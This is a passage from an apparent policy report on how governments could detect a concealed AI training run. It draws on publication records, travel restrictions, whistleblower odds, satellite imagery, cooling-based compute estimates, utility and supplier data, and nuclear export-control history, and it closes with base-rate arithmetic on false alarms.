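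The percentages are rough, because a catalogue of papers can mix up people who share a name. The list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. The first study also describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published biographies place his education and career in China. Mistakes like these would make the workforce look more international than it is. OpenAlex also misses jobs that produced no papers, which would have the opposite effect.

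Comparing the two studies suggests that the records are also unstable. In the 2025 study, 31 people had written for all five papers, and 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had worked only in China. In the 2026 study, 31 people had written for all seven. They should be the same 31, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, but only ten were now listed as having worked only in China. A few may have gone abroad since, but corrections or new errors in the catalogue seem at least as likely.

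Even perfect records would help in DeepSeek's case only because it published its researchers' names. A concealed project would publish none, and the state could staff it without recruiting from any foreign company. In the first study, 53 of DeepSeek's authors had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, or its many affiliates. If investigators tried to make up for the missing names by treating everyone who studied at such places as a suspect, that would be a form of profiling.

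### Travel limits

China's travel restrictions on AI staff are another clue for foreign companies. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that China was restricting overseas travel by top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials reportedly feared that Western companies would poach them. Conference organisers might notice such restrictions when speakers cancel, and foreign employers might notice when candidates cannot come to an interview.

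Broader rules took effect on 15 September. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they are deemed a potential threat to national technology security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that the rules cover illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security.

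Two weeks later, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, reported that China had extended its travel limits on leading AI specialists to their spouses and children. The specialists include founders of promising start-ups as well as senior researchers and managers at large companies. They need permission from the central authorities in Beijing even for short private trips.

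An investigator would learn the most from a travel ban if it covered an obscure group that had previously travelled freely. Sudden limits on forty engineers at a provincial institute, for example, would be worth looking into. Limits on nearly every prominent AI specialist reveal little, because it was already clear that Beijing values them and wants to keep their knowledge at home. They also give foreigners fewer chances to meet these specialists and hear about their work.

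### People who report from inside

An insider can provide much stronger evidence than any pattern of hiring or silence. An engineer on a hidden run may know how many chips it uses, where they are, who pays for them and what the model is for. The Soviet Union had both kinds of evidence in 1942. Flyorov could infer from the silence in journals that foreign physicists had something to hide. Cairncross passed on a British report that stated a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and described how to produce it.

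At first, Soviet officials did nothing with the British report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that information this good was a trap. When Kurchatov finally read the report in late 1942, he recognised the work of very good physicists and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. A government that receives a tip about a training run would likewise need specialists who could tell whether the reported chip numbers, power use and training schedule were consistent with each other.

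Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among six possible ways to verify an AI agreement, and also propose staff interviews and the use of national intelligence agencies. All three have precedents and need little new technology, so governments could start using them before they had secure monitoring devices for chips. Without a treaty, a government hiding a run would be unlikely to allow the interviews. Whether a whistleblower programme succeeds depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

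A simple calculation shows how much loyalty matters. Suppose 150 people know enough to expose a run, about as many as the researchers and engineers credited on V3. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 78%

If each employee's chance of reporting is 0.1%, the chance that at least one reports falls to 14%. The real chance could be lower still, because the developer can choose loyal staff and tell most of them only what their jobs require. Employees would also all face the same punishment, so their decisions would not be independent. China's limits on relatives' travel make reporting more dangerous, since an engineer who escapes may have to leave a family behind.

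Insiders' tips can also be wrong. A technician may mistake an inference cluster for a training run, and a dismissed employee or someone hoping for a reward may exaggerate. But if a tip names a building, investigators can check it, and they can often start by buying a satellite image.

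## Satellite images, power and building records

A recent high-resolution image of a suspected site costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation is a research group that also studies images of nuclear sites. Companies such as Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs take the pictures, but someone still has to choose which locations to examine.

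### Finding the building

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a commercial database. In one case, The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared its buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they also happened to find Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

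A modern AI data centre differs from a factory or warehouse in having cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, which makes it harder to recognise.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have pixels 10 metres wide, which is sharp enough to show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Older images are easier to get than new ones, so an analyst who learns of a site late can still reconstruct its history.

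Past satellite images can contradict an owner's claims. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. The federation found that an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork still looked incomplete in August.

Building records provide details missing from satellite images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough generators to back up the whole site, so the total capacity is a rough measure of the site's size, although operators of the largest AI sites increasingly buy less backup. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Local governments differ in what they publish, especially outside the United States.

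Analysts can also check permits against images. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines. The federation says the permits covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment is useful because it has to carry away nearly all the heat that the chips produce. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

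IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the servers and network use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Under Epoch AI's model, their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW. With an illustrative overhead factor of 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of IT power.

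The next step depends on the chips. Google mostly uses its own, but suppose the building held Nvidia B200s, which draw up to 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each. Epoch AI's figures for a server of this kind multiply that by 1.74 to cover the other components and the network, giving about 2.09 kW per chip. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e:

191 MW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 92,000 chips

92,000 × 2.5 ≈ 230,000 H100e

The true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same equipment can run at different settings. That would put the building between 115,000 and 460,000 H100e. In Omaha, a permit narrows the range by listing the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

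Guessing the wrong chip can cause an even larger error. The same building would hold only about 91,000 H100e at about 2.1 kW per H100e, the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI usually infers the chip from the owner's known purchases at the time. An analyst looking at a hidden site in China might not know who owned it, or whether the racks held Huawei chips or smuggled Blackwells.

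The model has done better in practice than its theoretical error suggests. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exact. Where Epoch AI had some other figure for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the reference data, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. Epoch AI also once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

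### How much Epoch AI has found

Press accounts give different figures for the share of the world's AI computing in Epoch AI's database, mainly because the database has grown quickly. The often-quoted 15% dates from November 2025. According to Epoch AI's own announcement, the database then covered 13 large sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that customers worldwide had received. (Those rounded numbers give 17%.)

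The 15% was therefore a share of delivered computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported it that way, but Koopmanschap and Barten later applied it to a newer total of 20.2 million chips, even though chips differ greatly in computing power. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) gave 27% for July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September.

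| Date | Sites covered | Estimated share of delivered AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | Nearly 100 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

Most of the other 54% is not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and has searched the United States more thoroughly than other countries, so it leaves out many ordinary data centres. Some of Amazon's buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model does not work on them.

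Epoch AI can name the owners of about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips, but it can place a much smaller share in specific buildings. An investigator needs both the owner and the location to rule out a hidden cluster.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the best public example of what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings there. They concluded the northern group probably held no powerful AI chips because it had few cooling towers. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two groups had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

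They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured ghost images around them. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves between them, so each colour shows it in a different place. These and other signs, such as parked cars, suggested that three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026.

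Written sources account for the reduction from 286 MW to the 170 MW in Epoch AI's database. A report on the Horinger area put rack occupancy at about 76%, which lowers the estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW. A local government notice from September suggested that one of the buildings was complete but not yet operating, and excluding it removes another 46 MW.

No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, with a range of about 3% to 13% if the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

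This range is precise enough to compare the two sites, since Horinger is far behind even at the top of it. It is less helpful for judging whether Horinger could do a particular training run. If the whole site worked on one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would complete about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the central estimate, 1.1 × 10^26 at the bottom of the range and 4.4 × 10^26 at the top. Only the top figure would be enough for the example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

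Horinger was also easy to find. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe the type of server installed there. China's state media promote other sites in the region. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) carries a Xinhua report that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops. An analyst can compare such totals with the combined capacity of the sites already found, but a government hiding a cluster would presumably leave it out.

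TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the project as its source. An analyst with that lead can search one region for construction, which is much easier than searching all of China.

### Small, reused and underground sites

Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold is much lower, at 10 MW, because it applies to recognising a data centre in an image of the right place, which is easier than finding that place among millions of buildings. The threshold rests on a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large sites from images alone.

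Sites get harder to recognise around 10 MW because of how they are cooled. A site with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100e fits entirely into a 12-metre container.

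The example cluster, at about 140 MW, is well above both thresholds if it occupies one site and nobody disguises it. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. They estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, which would leave enough for ten example clusters.

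Moving into an existing factory avoids most new construction, the stage that satellite images show best. Colossus 1 occupies a former appliance factory. The federation could still identify its substations, turbines and cooling equipment, but it knew where to look, and xAI was not trying to hide them. Such equipment would be less conspicuous at a factory that already needed a lot of power and cooling.

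An underground site hides the building and servers but still has to get rid of heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that the excavation could pass for mining or civil engineering. It also suggests that underground and disguised industrial sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are operating.

Thermal images could help detect data centres that are already running. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says such images often show a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is a sales claim about known sites. Finding an unknown site among other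 warm industrial buildings would be much harder.

### What utilities and suppliers could add

A power company knows about a large site before anyone can photograph it, because the owner has to ask for a connection. It also knows how much electricity the site uses, while an image shows only the equipment's capacity. Epoch AI estimates average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity.

Information from a utility can help analysts estimate a data center's power supply from satellite images. In July 2024, Memphis's public utility published a satellite image of xAI's Colossus 1 labeled with the capacities of an existing substation and a planned one. The planned substation's stated capacity was 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation of about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity. In May 2025, the utility confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 MW.

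A meter reading is more ambiguous without a name attached. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some far larger than the example cluster. A site with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records, although gas turbines are visible from above.

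Foreign investigators can rarely get these records. State-owned companies run China's grid and have no reason to share customers' data with another government. A Malaysian utility might help if its own government asked, which could help investigators detect training runs on clusters rented there.

Equipment suppliers are another possible source. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents. A chiller manufacturer knows the capacity it sold, and its technicians may later visit the site. The builder Mortenson has publicly described its work on Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A Chinese state project could avoid foreign suppliers by buying domestic equipment.

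### Capacity and use

DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, is the world's fifth-largest known AI data centre by power. Its 473 MW of IT power is more than three times what the example cluster needs. But an image of the site, like a location check on its chips, would not show who the tenant was or what the machines were computing.

Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that national totals have the same limitation. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it covered and China had 15%, but many of these machines were available to remote customers in other countries.

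Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can reliably distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye relied partly on Huawei's documents to make that distinction, and they think the campus probably serves many customers. If it does, the largest run there could be much smaller than the site's capacity allows. Huawei, unlike an imagery firm, would know how it divides the machines among customers.

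## What company tips achieved in nuclear nonproliferation

Companies have been reporting suspicious nuclear orders since the 1970s, and their record is the best available guide to what tips about AI chips could achieve. A company that receives a strange order has more evidence than Flyorov had in 1942, when he had only missing journal articles to go on. It has a technical specification, a delivery address and a stated purpose, and it can ask for more information.

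Secret programmes have to buy abroad because enriching uranium takes a lot of equipment. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Several programmes have used gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. A plant needs thousands of them, along with vacuum pumps, strong metals, and inverters, which turn mains electricity into the high-frequency current that drives the motors. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, countries have rarely managed to buy complete plants in secret, so they collect parts, drawings and materials. Many of the parts are dual-use goods, which ordinary factories also need.

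One supplier seldom has enough information to recognise a weapons programme. It may notice that an order does not suit the customer, refuse it, and tell its government who asked for what and why. Officials can then compare the report with enquiries that other companies have received, sometimes in other countries, and ask what kind of plant would need all of those items.

### Inverters for Pakistan

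In 1975, Pakistan made its first known approach for inverters to Emerson, an American-owned electronics company in Swindon, England. Officials from Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, the three countries behind the enrichment company URENCO, knew about the approach by that October but took no further action. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of a British government letter, gives their reasons. The inverter model was unclassified, so the approach did not suggest a leak from the Dutch plant. Inverters also had many uses outside the nuclear field, and nobody treated Pakistan as a sensitive country.

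Only the point about other uses holds up well. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and by August US intelligence thought Pakistan was likely to press ahead with its own weapons programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan also stole URENCO's centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, where the authorities already suspected him of spying in 1975.

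In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan wanted Emerson's inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. British officials suspected the inverters were really for centrifuges but found no law that would let them stop the sale, according to a British note attached to a US State Department memorandum, Locke (1978), *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. Emerson sent small shipments in 1977.

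In March 1978, Weargate, a purchasing agent for the Pakistani government, placed a much larger order for £2 million worth of inverters, supposedly for a textile mill. Emerson's managing director, E. S. Harris, told the Department of Energy that the specification resembled that of the inverters at Britain's own enrichment plant. Government and industry experts agreed that enrichment was the likely use. Kit Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, knew the factory named in the order and pointed out that it had no means of spinning cloth.

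The company raised the alarm over the 1978 order, though accounts differ. Some histories date serious government concern from July 1978, when the anti-nuclear MP Frank Allaun asked about the inverters in Parliament. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, found from British files that Harris had warned the government four months earlier. Craig also writes that Harris was contacting the department "yet again", so he had warned it before. The National Security Archive credits British customs officials, who noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases and may have helped to connect them.

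A company can be a reliable source and still hope that officials will decide there is no problem. Emerson still wanted the business. It told the government that losing the order would hurt its workforce, and it complained publicly when the government pressed it to withdraw. In 1980 it reported another possible Pakistani order, explained how much it had lost on the Weargate contract, and said it was willing to supply the goods, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023).

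British officials raised the matter with American officials in March 1978. Allen Locke of the State Department replied that the United States had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges. His superior, Joe Nye, questioned the "quality and dependability" of the British intelligence. A CIA study that April focused on plutonium, the other possible material for a bomb, because Pakistan was openly trying to buy a French plant that could extract it from used reactor fuel. American analysts had made a similar mistake about China, expecting its first bomb test to use plutonium, but the 1964 test used enriched uranium.

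The Americans had also assumed they would notice a secret centrifuge programme. A 1974 estimate called it "highly unlikely" that a country could build one without giving some sign. In this case the sign reached Washington from a British electronics company, but analysts gave it little weight because they were looking for something else.

Britain began requiring export licences for high-frequency inverters on 9 November 1978, eight months after Harris's warning. By then a third of the order had already gone to Pakistan, according to a question from Allaun in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). Pakistan could also buy the rest from other countries, and *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes how British officials listed possible suppliers so that they could approach those governments too. Pakistan also learned to copy the inverters. Another file summary, *Pages 125-129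 from FCO 372113* (2023), notes that the country already had similar inverters, trained engineers and enough design information to have an ordinary electronics company make copies.

The campaign continued after the ban. Over the next three years the US State Department sent foreign governments about 300 protests over sensitive exports to Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed tighter controls had delayed the enrichment programme by two years. The agency had a reason to claim success, but some delay is plausible. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

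Emerson was right about what the inverters were for, but its tip had little effect on the first shipments because Britain had no law against them. The later ban came after Pakistan had learned much of what it needed.

### What Iraq's suppliers could not reveal

Iraq's nuclear programme shows that companies can report accurately on several purchases and still miss the main project. In 1988 CSI Technologies, a Californian company, told US officials about a suspicious order for capacitors suitable for detonating a nuclear weapon. A customs agent posed as a company employee, and in March 1990 British customs officers arrested several people at London's Heathrow airport. The Court of Appeal later quashed the convictions of two of them. According to *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993), the New Jersey furnace maker Consarc also warned the US Commerce Department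 that Iraq might divert the company's furnaces to weapons work, but still ran into trouble over the contract.

These reports were evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they did not show how it planned to get the uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. It turns uranium into charged particles and sends them through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so collectors can catch the two isotopes separately.

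Foreign analysts had little reason to expect Iraq to use the method, because it uses enormous amounts of electricity and the United States had largely abandoned it for enriching uranium. Its main components, such as large iron magnets, copper windings and vacuum chambers, would also have looked less suspicious to suppliers than centrifuge parts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear sites, mostly visited places that Iraq had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts that the agency's safeguards system largely missed the programme.

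Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much greater access. With a defector's help, they exposed the electromagnetic programme, which a decade of purchasing records had not revealed. The defector described the programme, and in June inspectors photographed lorries carrying the huge magnets away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

### How Leybold changed its policy

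Iraq had also bought from Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces. In November 1982 two Iraqi officials visited the company to learn about electron beam welders without revealing that they worked for the nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors later linked two Leybold welders to Iraq's centrifuge work. They first suspected that the machines had special attachments for centrifuge rotors, but later accepted as plausible the company's explanation that the attachments were standard fittings for tubes.

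Leybold told Albright and Gray that the staff involved had not known enough to be suspicious. But Albright (2002) writes in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* that an Iraqi trip report from a different negotiation convinced him that Leybold officials knew a proposed foundry would make uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry, Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme, and no prosecution succeeded. The disagreement matters when relying on tips because a supplier that has helped a secret programme is unlikely to report it.

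Leybold lost business in Japan and the United States because of bad publicity. It appointed new management in October 1990 and dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. In March 1992 its board adopted a charter that put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of sales, even for legal exports.

For each sale, employees had to complete forms that followed the order from the first enquiry to shipment. One form had 26 questions, including whether the customer would explain the rest of the project and let Leybold's staff see other parts of the plant. The shipping department could not release anything, even to a German customer, without the export control office's signature. That office had handled about 3,500 cases by 1993.

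The company also kept a database of enquiries, which could reveal a refused customer trying again under another name. After Leybold turned down an Indian request, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok. Leybold refused again, and the request came back from a firm in Moscow. Bernhard Herkert, who ran the control office, said such attempts had happened "more than once". The first enquiry might have been innocent, but the repeated attempts through other countries suggested that the buyer was hiding something.

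The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost sales, and the company paid India a substantial penalty for refusing to start up a furnace it had already supplied. It also refused to supply spare parts for about 100 vacuum pumps at an Israeli nuclear research centre. The centre warned that some of the pumps might stop working permanently. Nvidia's refusal to repair smuggled chips is similar, except that Leybold knew exactly who its customer was.

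Leybold needed to know which trading companies were fronts, but Germany and the United States had no central databases of them and classified much of what they knew. Without this information, a company may refuse harmless customers and accept dangerous ones. In 2017 Leybold was still asking buyers for end-user declarations to help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. This makes it something of an exception, since exportcontrols.info warns that companies' vigilance is often short-lived.

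### The aluminium tubes

Analysts made their next major error about Iraq too, but this time they saw a nuclear programme that did not exist. In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes made in China. Officials seized a shipment in Jordan that summer. Analysts learned the alloy, dimensions and required precision from the commercial order, and they could examine the seized tubes.

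CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors because the alloy was strong enough and the precision seemed excessive for a cheap weapon. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The walls were about three times as thick as they would expect in a rotor, and the dimensions matched those of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

The State Department's intelligence bureau thought that the quantity of tubes was too large for a centrifuge programme and that Iraq's buyers were surprisingly careless about secrecy. Even clear signs of secrecy would have been ambiguous, because United Nations sanctions restricted such tubes whatever their purpose, which gave Iraq a reason to hide an order of tubes for rockets too.

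In October 2002, most US agencies nevertheless treated the tubes as strong evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets. The US-led team that searched Iraq after the war reached much the same conclusion.

The information from industry about the tubes was accurate, but more of it would not necessarily have helped, because the dispute was about engineering and a rocket factory could have placed exactly the same order. Analysts' expectations also affected their judgment. Before 1991, those expectations had led them to overlook the magnets for electromagnetic enrichment, and they missed Iraq's programme. That failure probably made them quicker to believe in a programme afterwards, and this new expectation led them to misread the tubes.

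### The *BBC China*

By then Khan's network was selling enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and had spread its manufacturing among companies in several countries. A Malaysian firm, Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of centrifuge parts for a customer in Dubai. Malaysian police later accepted that the firm had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of these parts to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. At the German government's request, the owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. Another container of parts went unnoticed and reached Libya in March 2004. Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure added to the pressure, but Libya had been holding secret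 talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003.

The manufacturer did not alert the authorities. American and British agencies had spent years infiltrating the network. One of its members, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, supervised work at the Malaysian factory and later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment. If so, the decisive information came from inside a supplier, but not from its management. The shipowner's help mattered only once the agencies knew which ship to stop.

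Other companies noticed enough to ask questions but did not ask them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes Swiss firms that accepted large payments from Khan's network. One, the valve maker VAT, had asked its government for approval and received it, because Swiss rules banned only complete centrifuges. A company that follows the law can therefore help a secret programme, and its government may see no reason to pass the matter on.

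### Collecting refused enquiries

Tarvainen (2009) writes in *Unfair Trade* that the IAEA had detected weak signs of undeclared nuclear work in Libya but could not tell whether they were important. In November 2004 the IAEA created a unit, which Tarvainen headed, to bring together what it knew about secret nuclear trade. Allison and Herzog see a wider pattern of improvements following crises. After Iraq, the IAEA gained broader inspection rights in countries that agreed to them, and after Khan, investigators began to combine trade and shipping data.

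In 2006, the IAEA began asking governments and companies for procurement information, especially about enquiries that companies had not fulfilled and exports that governments had blocked. Countries that accept the broader inspections must declare exports of certain nuclear equipment, but these declarations don't cover sales that never happened. A refused enquiry can still show what a programme lacks and which technical route it has chosen. The enquiry may also come before the buyer has any equipment to install.

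Completed sales are still important for estimating what a country already has, but they tend to be the purchases that looked innocent enough to pass a check. Refused orders include those that a knowledgeable seller thought strange, so a larger share of them are real attempts at illicit procurement, although refusals also reflect sellers' prejudices about particular countries.

By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 countries, and several were voluntarily providing information. The IAEA's secretariat had proposed that the agency's governing board ask every member state for such information, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on a recommendation. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, told each other about blocked exports but did not regularly tell the IAEA. Because the IAEA keeps companies' reports confidential,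 outsiders cannot tell how many led to a discovery.

### How AI chips differ

An order for high-frequency inverters stood out because few factories needed them. But AI chips sell in the millions to lawful buyers worldwide, and an order for 10,000 could come from a new cloud business. A chip seller therefore has to judge the customer more than the product.

The purpose of chips is easier to identify than that of aluminium tubes. Analysts could argue for two years about whether a tube was a rocket body or a centrifuge rotor, but a server full of Nvidia's best chips is almost certainly for AI. Analysts may not know who will use the server or whether they will train a model.

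A more serious difference is that a training run can finish before a government acts on a tip. About eight months passed between Harris's warning in March 1978 and the British ban in November, enough time for a developer with its chips installed to complete the 90-day example run twice. In the Megaspeed case, about two years passed between the start of the US investigation and the company's blacklisting. A tip about chips is therefore most useful while the buyer is still collecting them and building the site, which can take longer than the run.

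A late tip about a training run is also less useful than a late tip about an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant has to run for a long time, and it can leave traces of uranium that inspectors detect years later. After a training run, the chips can return to ordinary work, and the finished model's parameters can fit on a single hard drive. Investigators might still show that a cluster existed, but they would have trouble proving what it had trained.

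Because there is no AI treaty, the Pakistani case is more relevant than the Iraqi or Libyan ones. Iraq and Libya had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade them to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan had not, so the programme Britain suspected broke no such promise, and no inspector had a right to visit it. Britain could control its own exports and ask other governments to do the same. The United States is in a similar position with Chinese training runs. It can stop shipments and blacklist companies, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in China to check a tip.

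Export controls are more effective when chip making is concentrated in a few companies. When Emerson stopped supplying inverters, Pakistan could buy from another country or copy the design. A buyer refused by Nvidia cannot easily find an equivalent chip, as Huawei's use of TSMC dies ordered through another firm suggests. If controls could delay an AI developer by two years, as US officials claimed they had delayed Pakistan, the delay would matter far more, because a model can become outdated in that time.

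But concentration also means that fewer companies have a chance to report a suspicious order. India's request went from Leybold in Germany to traders in Bangkok and Moscow, and any other pump maker the traders approached could have reported it. If TSMC accepts a false explanation for an order of millions of dies, no other foundry receives the same enquiry. The few companies involved also have far more to lose than Leybold, which gave up tens of millions of marks in sales. Megaspeed alone imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

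Leybold's methods would transfer more easily further down the supply chain, where there are more sellers. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and their distributors could report refused orders to a shared database, with the quantity, delivery address, payer and stated end user. A customer refused by Dell in Singapore would then be easier to recognise if it used a new company in Malaysia to request the same servers from Supermicro. The IAEA collects such reports for nuclear equipment, but no international agency does so for AI chips. A US agency could start with American sellers, but it would miss enquiries to foreign resellers unless their governments cooperated.

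Whoever ran the database would also have to avoid the mistake Washington made over Pakistan. An analyst who expects a hidden run to need 100,000 Nvidia chips in one building may dismiss orders for foreign memory bound for a Huawei cluster, or small purchases for dozens of separate sites. The database would encourage that expectation, because most of the orders that American sellers refuse will be for American chips.

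## How far the combined evidence can be trusted

Concealed training runs are rare, so most of what even an accurate detector flags will be ordinary activity. If sellers pooled their records of refused orders, an analyst searching the database would find many customers who look suspicious, most of them innocent. Cloud providers' alarms and satellite images have the same problem.

### Why most alarms would be false

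Suppose cloud providers handle 100,000 large rented jobs in a year, and 100 of them are concealed training runs. Their detector detects 98.9% of the concealed runs and wrongly flags 3.06% of the other jobs.

| | Concealed runs | Other jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 3,057 | 3,156 |
| No alarm | 1 | 96,843 | 96,844 |

Only about 3% of the alarms are right, so an investigator who followed up all of them would question 31 innocent customers for each concealed run. The detector would still help, because a flagged job is about 30 times as likely as an average one to be a concealed run.

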